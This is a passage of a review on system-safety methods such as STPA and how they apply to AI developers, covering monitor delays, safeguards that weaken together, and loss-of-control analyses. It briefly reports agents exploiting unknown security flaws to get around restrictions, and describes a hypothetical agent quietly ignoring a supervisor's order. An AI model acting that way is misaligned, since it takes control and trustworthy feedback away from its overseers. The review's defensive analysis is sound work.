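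She proposes watching the assumptions that designers made about a particular system. For example, the designers of TCAS, a device that warns airline pilots of an impending collision, assumed that airliners fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, which was expected to hold for about 20 years after 1990. If either assumption fails, engineers need to redo the calculations that depend on it.

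Other assumptions concern people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The designers had assumed that pilots would follow TCAS in such a conflict, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. But for a long time the airline had not trained its pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, and the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night. Someone could have checked both facts before the collision.

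Each indicator should state the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. For the tanker delivery, one might read:

- **Assumption:** someone reads the gauge no more than 15 minutes before pumping starts.
- **Check:** compare the times of the gauge readings with the pump's log.
- **Timing:** every Monday, by someone who is not responsible for meeting the delivery schedule.
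- **Action:** if any reading was older, require drivers to enter a new one before the pump will start, and find out why the operator stopped making the walk.

Leveson wants people to agree in advance on how to respond to bad news, because they tend to explain it away when it comes. As in STPA, she asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating the probability, and this produces long lists. An early version of the method identified 250 risks in NASA's new safety organisation, although most did not need constant checking.

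Some evidence suggests that the approach finds useful signs. Ioannis Dokas and his colleagues used a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, who adopted 14. It is unknown whether this prevented any accidents, and Leveson says more careful evaluations are necessary.

### Lessons that AI developers may not have learned

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors in July 2026, argues that AI developers are repeating the organisational mistakes behind earlier disasters. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.) The paper lists six: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over safety, constant rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and passing responsibility down to operators and users.

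Most of its evidence comes from other industries. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, found in an internal test that rising interest rates could hurt it, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. One of the few AI cases is a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent. In another, an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, and prosecutors charged the safety driver although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist.

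These cases show that the mistakes can occur with AI, but not how common they are at the companies building frontier models. For example, the paper asserts that safety reviews at AI developers lack a veto, but it doesn't compare how different companies make release decisions. Its most useful positive example is site reliability engineering, a software industry practice that Google developed. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and a team that uses up this "error budget" has to delay new features. The rule is deliberately hard to override. This is close to what Leveson recommends, because the response is settled before anyone is under pressure to launch.

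Kroll and his co-authors also reject existential risk from AI as a framing. They argue that it concerns hypothetical inventions, draws attention away from present harms, and comes from a community that favours narrow technical solutions. They are right that a model's danger depends on what people connect it to. But this is no reason to exclude human extinction from the list of losses, and engineers routinely apply methods such as STPA to systems before they are built. The likelihood of such a catastrophe is a separate question, and the paper's lessons from past accidents can't settle it.

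### AI agents that run operations

Software companies keep engineers on call to repair services when they fail. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, proposes giving this work to AI agents, which would call a person only when they were stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. He worries about incidents that the agents try to solve but can't. The people who step in then have to understand a problem that was too hard for the agents, along with everything the agents did while trying to fix it, and they may have to counteract changes the agents are still making.

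This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite a case of it. He does point to incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used previously unknown security flaws to get around restrictions and finish their tasks. He writes that a human colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and he thinks more capable agents will become harder to predict.

Such a team could easily drift. Every month of successful repairs is a reason to give the agents more permissions and the engineers less practice, much as every safe landing was a reason to keep flying with damaged O-rings. Companies could reduce the danger by making agents stop after two failed repairs, and by giving engineers one switch that freezes all the agents, which the engineers would need to practise using.

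### Drift when the technology keeps changing

NASA misread the trend even after nearly five years of flights with the same joint. A company that replaces its AI model every few months has less time to learn what is normal. The safety boundary may also move even if the work doesn't change. For example, giving an agent access to the company's email might be fairly safe with one model but dangerous with the next, which is better at getting around restrictions.

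Leveson's method partly deals with this. For foreseeable changes, she recommends "signposts", events that automatically trigger a new review. The release of a new model is an obvious signpost. Any assumption about what the model can or will do should then count as unproven until someone retests it. Regulators will struggle to keep pace by writing detailed rules, which Rasmussen says typically took six to ten years in the United States. Setting goals and requiring companies to show how they meet them is faster, but it leaves most of the checking to the companies.

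Assumptions about people and organisations outlast individual models, so they are the best place to look for drift. A company can track how many permissions its agents hold, how often managers waive a failed safety test, and how long employees spend on each action they approve. Such figures can be ambiguous. If reviewers used to reject 2 per cent of an agent's actions and now reject 0.5 per cent, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading them.

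A company can separate the two explanations by planting mistakes for reviewers to catch, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to test their staff. If it added 200 harmful actions to the queue each quarter, contained so that they could do no damage, a fall in the share caught from 90 to 80 per cent would be too large to put down to chance. The fall would be a clear sign of drift even if the company had changed models in between, provided that the planted mistakes were equally hard to spot each time. But the company can only plant mistakes it has thought of, so the test would show little about whether reviewers could recognise unfamiliar mistakes made by a new model.

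## How well the methods work in established industries

Nobody knows how many hazards a real chemical plant contains, so it is much harder to tell whether a method such as STPA finds most of them than to test reviewers with a known number of planted mistakes. Supporters of STPA make three separate claims: that it finds more hazards than older methods, that it finds the ones that matter, and that using it prevents losses. Researchers can test the first claim by counting, but most of the hazards counted may be trivial. To test the second, they have to compare the method's results with real accidents or expert judgement. To test the third, they would need to compare organisations that use STPA with similar ones that don't.

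### Does STPA find more hazards?

In the best-controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each on a different system. The three systems were a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning device (TCAS). The groups rotated, so all three methods were used on each system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

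| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

These figures are averages over the three systems. STPA's lead in the number of requirements was statistically significant, but the measure does not show what share of the real hazards each method found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it "recall", which normally means that share, but they calculated it as a share of all the requirements the students wrote down. The three figures add up to exactly 100 per cent, so the total apparently counts a requirement twice if two methods found it. A group could raise its score by writing more requirements, whether or not the extra ones were important.

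STPA's users listed 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA's users but took 23 per cent longer, so they listed only about 10 per cent more per minute. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own catalogue of control flaws, which probably favoured STPA. The study had only three group reports for each method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found no such advantage. The researchers applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes, and got results similar to those of an STPA of the same system that Sulaman had published in 2014. One reason may be that they used a broad version of FMEA, which covered software defects, errors at the interfaces between components, timing and security as well as broken parts. But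 the comparison covers a single, simplified system, and at least one of the researchers already knew the STPA results, which may have made the two analyses more alike.

By contrast, Leveson and several co-authors analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes in 2014 and, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, reported that STPA identified hazards the aviation industry's recommended process had left out, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations.

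STPA probably produces a longer list of potential problems than a fault tree or a basic FMEA when software and people play a large part in the system, since its steps direct analysts to examine both. It is uncertain whether STPA also finds more than a broad FMEA done by skilled analysts.

### Does it find the hazards that matter?

In 2022, Kamran Jamal and co-authors compared STPA with HAZOP at a fertiliser plant. Leveson calls their study the most scientific and useful comparison of the two methods, and complains that earlier ones often set expert HAZOP teams against beginners at STPA.

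Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP of its carbon dioxide removal system and recommended 436 actions. Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because there was no requirement for a valve supplying seal gas (which stops leaks around moving parts) to close whenever a reactor called the methanator shut down automatically. None of the 436 actions dealt with the missing requirement.

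An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant began operating. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the system less well, but it anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections that engineers later worked out.

This is good evidence that an expert HAZOP can miss a dangerous gap in a plant's control logic and that STPA can find it. It is much weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, because the test used an accident that HAZOP had already missed. Suppose each method independently catches 80 per cent of potential accidents. Engineers fix what the HAZOP finds, so only the accidents it missed can happen. STPA would catch four out of five of those and look much better, even though the two methods are equally good. A fairer test would have separate teams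 apply the two methods to the same new design and count the serious hazards each team missed.

The study also covers only one system and one accident. The STPA team could ask questions about the plant. The answers drew only on documents from before the fire, but the people who gave them may have known about it. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, appears to have co-written the study.

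A method may also find the right hazards or miss them depending on which team uses it. Salmon acknowledges in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that evidence on this is scarce. Much of it comes from Adam Hulme and colleagues at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and Walker compared practitioners' analyses of an accident with an expert analysis. The practitioners used CAST, the STAMP method for past accidents, and two alternatives, AcciMap and AcciNet. All three methods gave moderate results, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory.

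*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) examined whether practitioners get the same results when they repeat an analysis. Thirty practitioners analysed the fatal Uber crash of 2018 twice, four weeks apart. For CAST, the researchers supplied a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors, so the practitioners only had to match each factor to a control or feedback link and then classify the failure. The researchers wanted at least 80 per cent agreement. On average, practitioners matched 66 per cent of the factors to the same link both times and gave 43 per cent the same classification. When the researchers compared ten of the more experienced practitioners with one another, typical agreement was 61 per cent on the links and 56 per cent on the classifications.

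Practitioners still agreed with one another more when using CAST than when using AcciMap or AcciNet. This result is more credible because Salmon, who helped create AcciNet, apparently also helped run the workshops.

Real investigators might agree with each other even less, because they have to find the contributing factors and draw the control structure themselves. But they have more than an hour, can work in teams and may know the method better. Only two of the 30 participants rated their expertise in STAMP and CAST as medium or high before the training. The study also did not compare recommendations, and two analysts who classify a fault differently can still recommend the same repair.

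The choice of method may affect the findings even more than the choice of analyst. The same paper describes an earlier comparison of four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. Different analysts identified causes that overlapped by 65 per cent when they all used CAST and by 38 per cent when they all used AcciMap, but the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent.

STPA has done no better in this kind of test. When practitioners used it and two rival methods on two occasions, their results showed only weak to moderate agreement with their own earlier results and with an expert benchmark. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but the methods did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy or consistency. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, found STPA the most accurate of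 four methods, including FRAM. However, a different analyst applied each method, and all of them assessed the same invented workplace, so STPA may have scored highest because its analyst was the most skilled.

Working in teams should help. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals did poorly with another method, Net-HARMS, but their pooled results were significantly closer to an expert analysis. Pooling also collects everyone's false alarms, which someone then has to sort through. Some of those may be real hazards that the experts overlooked, because anything missing from the experts' list counts as an error in such tests.

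### STPA at Google

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running. It has since applied the method to some of its most complex systems. Each analysis took a matter of engineer-weeks, and together they found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could deal with before an outage. This is better evidence of practical value than the student experiment, because professionals were analysing systems they had to keep running. But the company's article does not estimate how many of these scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many an ordinary design review would have caught.

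The results also depend on people who know the method well. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that about half of those who registered for a three-day workshop attended, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. In an earlier two-day course, participants struggled to choose the right level of detail for a control structure. Google now wants beginners to start on their own before an expert joins them. A company without such experts probably won't find hundreds of scenarios in a few weeks.

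Most of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in STPA. Leveson invented it, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's pilot study included a developer of STPA software, and Google's account comes from engineers who want the rest of their industry to adopt the method. Their findings may still be right, but people who believe in a method tend to use it more carefully and choose problems that suit it. The Australian group has less reason to favour STPA, and its results are more mixed.

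### Does it prevent losses?

None of these studies compares accident rates with and without STPA. A project at the University of Queensland, for example, assessed STPA and three other methods for use in automated mining. The researchers reviewed the literature, held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry, and surveyed the participants. A project like this can show whether people in the industry find a method useful, but not whether it makes mines safer.

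SUBSAFE has the strongest record of outcomes. The US Navy began the programme about forty years before Leveson published STAMP, after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably given way, and that the crew then lost power and could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14 per cent below standard. If the untested joints were similar, the *Thresher* went to sea with about 400 substandard ones.

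The Navy set up SUBSAFE the same year and deliberately limited it to two goals, keeping water out of the hull and making sure that a crew can recover if water gets in. Shipyards must keep "objective quality evidence", such as a measurement or test result, for every part and piece of work that affects either goal, and the Navy does not certify a submarine without it. The Navy splits authority among the managers responsible for cost and schedule, the engineers who set technical standards, and the staff who check compliance, so a manager who is running late can't waive a standard alone. Auditors inspect the Navy's own offices as well as the shipyards.

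Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since. (The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, was not certified.) At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 more by now, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Better submarines are a more plausible explanation. The earlier losses include primitive boats and wartime accidents, and after the *Thresher* sank the Navy also improved the system for emptying ballast tanks in an emergency. Other navies provide a rough comparison. The French and Soviet navies both lost submarines at sea after 1963, which suggests the danger did not disappear as technology advanced. But Britain, whose submarines were outside the American programme, has not lost one at sea since 1951. SUBSAFE probably accounts for a good part of the American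 record, but nobody can say how much.

STPA did not contribute to SUBSAFE's safety record because it did not exist at the time. Leveson devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* to SUBSAFE because the programme follows principles that she later built into STAMP. It states its safety constraints, makes particular people responsible for them and uses audits as feedback. It also relies heavily on the older approach of making every joint and valve reliable. The Navy has advantages that few organisations share, including the power to refuse delivery as a customer and a product that changes slowly. The record is good evidence for strictly enforcing a few clear constraints over decades, but it provides little evidence about which method engineers should use to find them.

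A direct trial of STPA would be impractical in most heavy industries because major accidents are so rare. If a typical plant has one every hundred years and STPA halves the rate, researchers would have to follow about 470 plants with STPA and 470 without it for ten years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Software companies could run such a trial much more easily. If a typical online service has two serious outages a year and STPA halves that number, a one-year trial would need about 24 services in each group, or somewhat more if some services are much less reliable than others. A company with too few trained analysts to reach every team at once could randomly choose which services to analyse first and compare their outages with those of the services still waiting.

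## Hazard analyses of AI developers and their agents

Engineers at AI developers use AI agents to write some of their company's software. An agent that can edit this code may also be able to change the programs that test and monitor AI models, and a mistake in those programs could do more harm than an outage. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such dangers with STPA, FRAM and a third method, STECA.

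They analysed a generic frontier developer, pieced together from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws and research papers. They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards. AI monitors check what the agents do and pass suspicious cases to a small team of people, and an employee reviews code before it joins the shared codebase. At least some agents work in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach.

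In this study, "loss of control" means a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This is narrower than humanity permanently losing power over AI, and someone inside the company could check for it more easily.

The list of losses is also narrow, which is harder to defend. All six are losses to the company, such as stolen trade secrets, lost revenue and loss of control over its own codebase. Carlucci and colleagues leave deaths and any wider loss of human control to an analysis of society as a whole, to avoid blurring the system boundary. But the boundary marks what the analysts can change, so losses to people outside it can still count. A chemical company, for example, can count its neighbours' deaths as losses even though they live outside its site.

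### Why they set aside the older methods

Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability of a possible disaster by breaking it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the results. Other researchers have done this for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attackers' steps and decades of records. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave are still too immature to provide the probabilities.

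Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare accident from data on smaller failures, so the lack of past AI catastrophes doesn't by itself rule out an estimate. Developers may have some of these data. OpenAI, for example, has reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. But that number doesn't show how often the behavior that triggered an alert would have led to harm, so Carlucci and colleagues were right not to invent probabilities from the public record.

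The study rejected fault trees because these trace a loss back to failed parts and a triggering event, while people could lose control gradually without any part failing or any such event. FMEA has the same focus on parts, and HAZOP needs a process in which each stage has a clear design intent. These reasons are sensible, but the study didn't test the older methods on the same company. A broad FMEA did about as well as STPA in the comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, so a skilled team might have found many of the same problems using FMEA.

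### Duties without a named owner

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for analysing systems that are still being planned. Analysts take a description of how the system is meant to run and ask whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers' duties fit together. Frontier developers don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They tabulated 21 control relationships and found about 50 points on which the published plans looked incomplete, inconsistent or inadequate.

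The plans are most detailed about everyday safeguards such as monitoring and code review. The open questions there are mostly about capacity, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of new code. The plans are vaguer about who is in charge, and four duties have no named owner:

- deciding which sensitive resources a model may use, and keeping that decision up to date
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from the company's own use of its models, and summarising it every quarter
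- pausing or restricting a model, or falling back on a weaker one that people trust more
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The public record similarly doesn't show who writes the rules enforced by sandboxes, access controls, lists of permitted commands and automated security tests. Reviewers check one change at a time, so they could approve fifty small exceptions without anyone considering whether all fifty together are acceptable.

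Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can allow staff to use a model temporarily before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to cut back its use. Their own table weakens this point, because it gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The remaining gap is that the company can pause a model already in use, but the public documents don't identify who decides.

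These findings are all about documents, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that owners the documents don't name may exist. At Moerdijk, the missing nitrogen figure was dangerous because the operators worked from the instructions that omitted it. An engineer at an AI company probably doesn't work from its public safety framework, so the gaps mainly affect outsiders, who can't tell whether an unnamed owner exists.

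### Orders that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers above the codebase: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent, which takes orders from people and issues its own commands. They highlight an unsafe control action in which the safety team stops an agent after it has done harm. Even with a working off switch, the team may act too late because it saw the problem but had to wait for approval, or because the warning was stuck in a queue.

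Where developers have published their review times, a person looks at a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Agents sometimes work for hours or days at a stretch, and one that takes an action every ten seconds takes 180 in half an hour. The delay hardly matters if the agent is drafting code that someone will review anyway, but if it is changing live systems, the order to stop may come too late.

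The study's constraint to prevent this is poorly worded. It requires the delay in detecting and stopping an action to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. A clearer version that engineers could test would require that people be able to notice and stop an action before it does irreversible harm. When people can't do this, Carlucci and colleagues would have the company slow the agent or hold its output until reviewers catch up.

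Carlucci and colleagues also count stopping a healthy agent as unsafe. They link it to hazards such as safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, but the connection is hard to see. The more obvious danger is that the agent stops halfway through a change and leaves the system broken. Their later scenarios include this, but none of their eight hazards covers it, which suggests that the list is missing one.

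### Safeguards that loosen together

The researchers used FRAM to examine whether safeguards that work as designed can still weaken through ordinary use. They divided the work into six functions, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. Setting policy has the widest effects because it determines the rules for developers, agents, reviewers and monitors.

Over several months, managers may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that have never found a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. This is drift, but here the same pressures weaken every safeguard. Suppose the developer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes. One dangerous change in 1,000 will get past all three. If their miss rates double to 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 will get through.

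A model upgrade can suddenly leave gaps in monitoring, because engineers set up the monitors for the old model and the new one may behave differently or be able to do more. The risk is greater if staff start using the new model before its tests are complete.

Reviewers may also rely too much on the agent they are checking. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for evidence that supports it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could do this. Over time, agent-written code can become the standard by which people judge later code.

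These patterns are plausible, but FRAM depends on watching people work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. They also had to adapt the method, which normally assumes that technology varies little. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. The researchers report dropping two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it turned out to be an ordinary software quality issue.

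### How much the results depend on the analysts

Carlucci and colleagues present their results as candidates and expect that other analysts would have produced a different set. The repeated trials by Hulme and colleagues give good reason to believe this. Carlucci and colleagues also don't rank the hazards or estimate how likely they are, because that would require incident records that only developers have. A safety team using the list would still have to decide which hazards to address first.

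Language models did part of the analysis. One generated about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA, and a separate instance grouped them into 35 general ones. Models also suggested connections and patterns for the FRAM. The researchers reviewed the output, but a reviewer can spot a bad suggestion much more easily than a missing one. A language model is likely to propose dangers that people have often written about, and several on the final list, such as the normalisation of deviance, are familiar from earlier accidents.

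*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this problem by applying STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model. The controllers in this analysis include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The analysis led to 29 principles for the tool, each tied to a specific point in its code. These principles may make the tool work more systematically, but finding the hazards it misses would require comparing its results with expert analyses or real accidents.

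### A checklist for loss of control

Six months earlier, Fillingham had also worked on a more general study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The study considered what could go wrong with each part of a simple control loop in which people oversee a system that contains AI. It covered only the period when the system is in operation, and left out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training.

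Their table of causes combines familiar control problems with ones more specific to AI. The people in charge may misjudge what the AI can do, react too slowly, or depend on it so heavily that they are unwilling to switch it off. The AI may have goals that its designers didn't intend, or give misleading feedback. People may also relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong yet, even if that was only luck.

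In a less obvious scenario, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages, and a supervisor orders it to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent learns that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff, so it ignores the order. If the supervisor then forces it to comply, the staff become more likely to miss a real threat. The agent is right about the process, but the supervisor can't easily tell it from an agent that ignores orders for bad reasons. If the agent reported its objection instead of quietly disobeying, the supervisor would get the missing feedback.

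Analysts can best use the table as a checklist, like the prompts in a HAZOP. Its hazard column contains only a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", which they must replace with something specific. Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to apply to the chat monitor, but they had written it themselves and the case was hypothetical. They cite Simon Mylius's earlier STPA of a coding agent as evidence that STPA can find causes that less structured analyses may miss.

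Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for AI that is far more capable than people. If such a system were uncontrollable, no effective control structure would exist. They argue that trying to draw one could still be useful, because it might show designers that they shouldn't build the system.

### Systems that analysts could examine, and systems that don't exist

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) drew on more contact with the people who build AI. It applied STPA to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

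The steps of STPA carried over, but the roles in the control structure were less stable than in older systems. For example, the sepsis warning is only advice if the doctor may ignore it, but it partly controls her if the hospital requires her to follow it. The analysis also identified dangers that testing the model alone would miss. A warning system with acceptable accuracy could still contribute to a baby's death if the doctor misunderstood an alarm. What counted as a loss was more open to dispute than in aviation, and for the image generators it included loss of creativity and diversity.

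Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. Its additions include a class of scenarios that they describe as unique to AI, in which a system's abilities change faster than its safeguards. They overstate the difference, because Leveson already asks engineers to review their analysis when a system or its use changes. But developers can retrain a model much more often than manufacturers redesign a pacemaker, so they will need to review their analyses more often.

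Such analyses need not take long. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier study of image generators, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each STPA. But none of the three systems in the 2024 study was an agent that writes code for a frontier developer. Rismani and colleagues also warn that a careless team can follow the guideline and still miss social factors, because analysts are free to leave them out.

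The US Air Force used STPA in something closer to ordinary engineering practice. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe how a test squadron applied it before the first flight, in July 2023, of a large drone controlled by machine learning agents. The agents had learned to fly in simulation and now had to fly a real aircraft. Bowers belonged to the squadron, so this analysis, unlike that of Carlucci and colleagues, had a direct connection to the people running the test.

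Paul Salmon and his colleagues have instead studied systems that don't exist yet, those with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a broad range of abilities like a person's. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2020), they considered 15 categories of human factors methods for a fictional AI called Prometheus. They concluded that all the categories could help, although some methods needed extending.

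The group then imagined AGI in particular jobs. McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, identified 363 risks of letting AGI manage a road transport system. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, analysed an uncrewed combat aircraft and sorted the risks into five categories, including misaligned goals and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities they no longer use. Both studies used methods for examining what would happen if particular links or functions in a system broke down. The categories are useful prompts for designers. The 363 risks are possibilities generated by such a method, and nobody can check how many are real until someone builds a similar system.

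### Data that would test the findings

Coding agents already exist, so their developers could check most of what Carlucci and colleagues suggest. To find out whether orders come too late, a company could record the time from each harmful action to the alert and from the alert to the stop. It should look at the slowest cases as well as the average, because the slowest matter most and the average can obscure them. If 99 stops take five minutes each and one takes six hours, the average is still under nine minutes.

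The number and age of exceptions to the rules would show whether safeguards are loosening. If managers cancel old exceptions as fast as they grant new ones, this part of the drift pattern doesn't apply to that company. The amount of agent-written code per reviewer would show whether the volume of code is growing faster than the number of people who check it.

Planted mistakes can also show whether safeguards fail together. Suppose a company plants 200 harmful changes, and the reviewers and the monitor each miss 20. If their misses are independent, about two changes should get past both. If 12 do, the reviewers and the monitor tend to miss the same changes, and the company has less protection than the separate miss rates suggest. Running the same test before and after a model upgrade would show whether the monitor still works. The company could also measure the effect of the agent's explanations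 by hiding them from a random half of the reviewers until those reviewers had judged the code.

A company can act on some hazards before it has such results. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning STPA results into rules that software can enforce, covering where an agent may send data and in what order it may use its tools. A rule that keeps customer records out of outgoing messages is useful even if nobody knows how often an agent would have leaked them. But such rules protect only against hazards that the analysts thought of.

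### What the law makes developers disclose

Outsiders can't run most of these checks, because only developers have the data. Carlucci and colleagues describe what the law required of developers as of June 2026. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, assess the risk of a catastrophe from their internal use of AI, and summarise that assessment every quarter. They must also protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice require developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

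Regulators can't see a safeguard weakening from a published framework, which shows only that the safeguard is supposed to exist, or from an incident report, which comes after something has gone wrong. They would need regular figures on such things as monitoring coverage, response times, exceptions and the quality of reviews. Current law doesn't generally require these figures.

Publishing all of these figures could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public would have to trust the auditor, and an auditor who sees only the figures a developer has chosen to collect could miss the same things as the developer. Publishing who is responsible for each safety duty would be much simpler, because a developer could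 list the job titles on a single page without revealing much that an attacker could use.

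## Systems that change the environment they act on

Review times and miss rates describe a safeguard under the conditions in which a company measured them. Most safety analysis relies on such conditions staying the same. Analysts list the environments a system may meet, including the worst ones, and ask how it would behave in each. This works well for chemistry, because ethylbenzene reacts with copper oxide regardless of what Shell predicts. It works less well for human affairs, because when people act on a system's output, the system changes the environment that the analysts took as given.

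*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a model trained on hospital records that rated patients with asthma at lower risk from pneumonia. The records were accurate, but these patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to give them less care would remove the reason for their low risk. Testing the model on the old records wouldn't reveal this, because the prediction becomes wrong only after the hospital acts on it.

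### A model that helps produce its own data

Performativity is the effect of a prediction, model or policy on the data or behaviour it concerns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a mathematical form. In the paper, data come from D(θ), the distribution that results when a model with parameters θ (the numbers set during training) is in use, whereas machine learning theory usually assumes one fixed distribution. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on one piece of data z.

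"The best model" can now mean two things:

- A **stable** model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest average loss when each candidate faces the data that its own use would produce.

The paper illustrates the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. In one version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5, and each 0.1 increase in the forecast raises that probability by 0.02. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. This forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt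 and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, call these two routes to a low loss learning and steering. A low loss alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

Companies usually cope with changing data by retraining the model, deploying it and repeating the process. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd.
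- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A larger γ pins down the best model more firmly.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change by one unit.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The distance therefore shrinks when εβ/γ is below 1, but retraining can fail to converge when it is 1 or more.

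Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a day people will spend on a channel. Without promotion, they would watch 10 minutes on average. The site promotes channels with high predictions, so the average becomes 10 + εθ, where θ is the prediction. Retraining sets the next prediction to the average that the last one produced. With squared error as the loss, γ equals β, so the limit is ε < 1.

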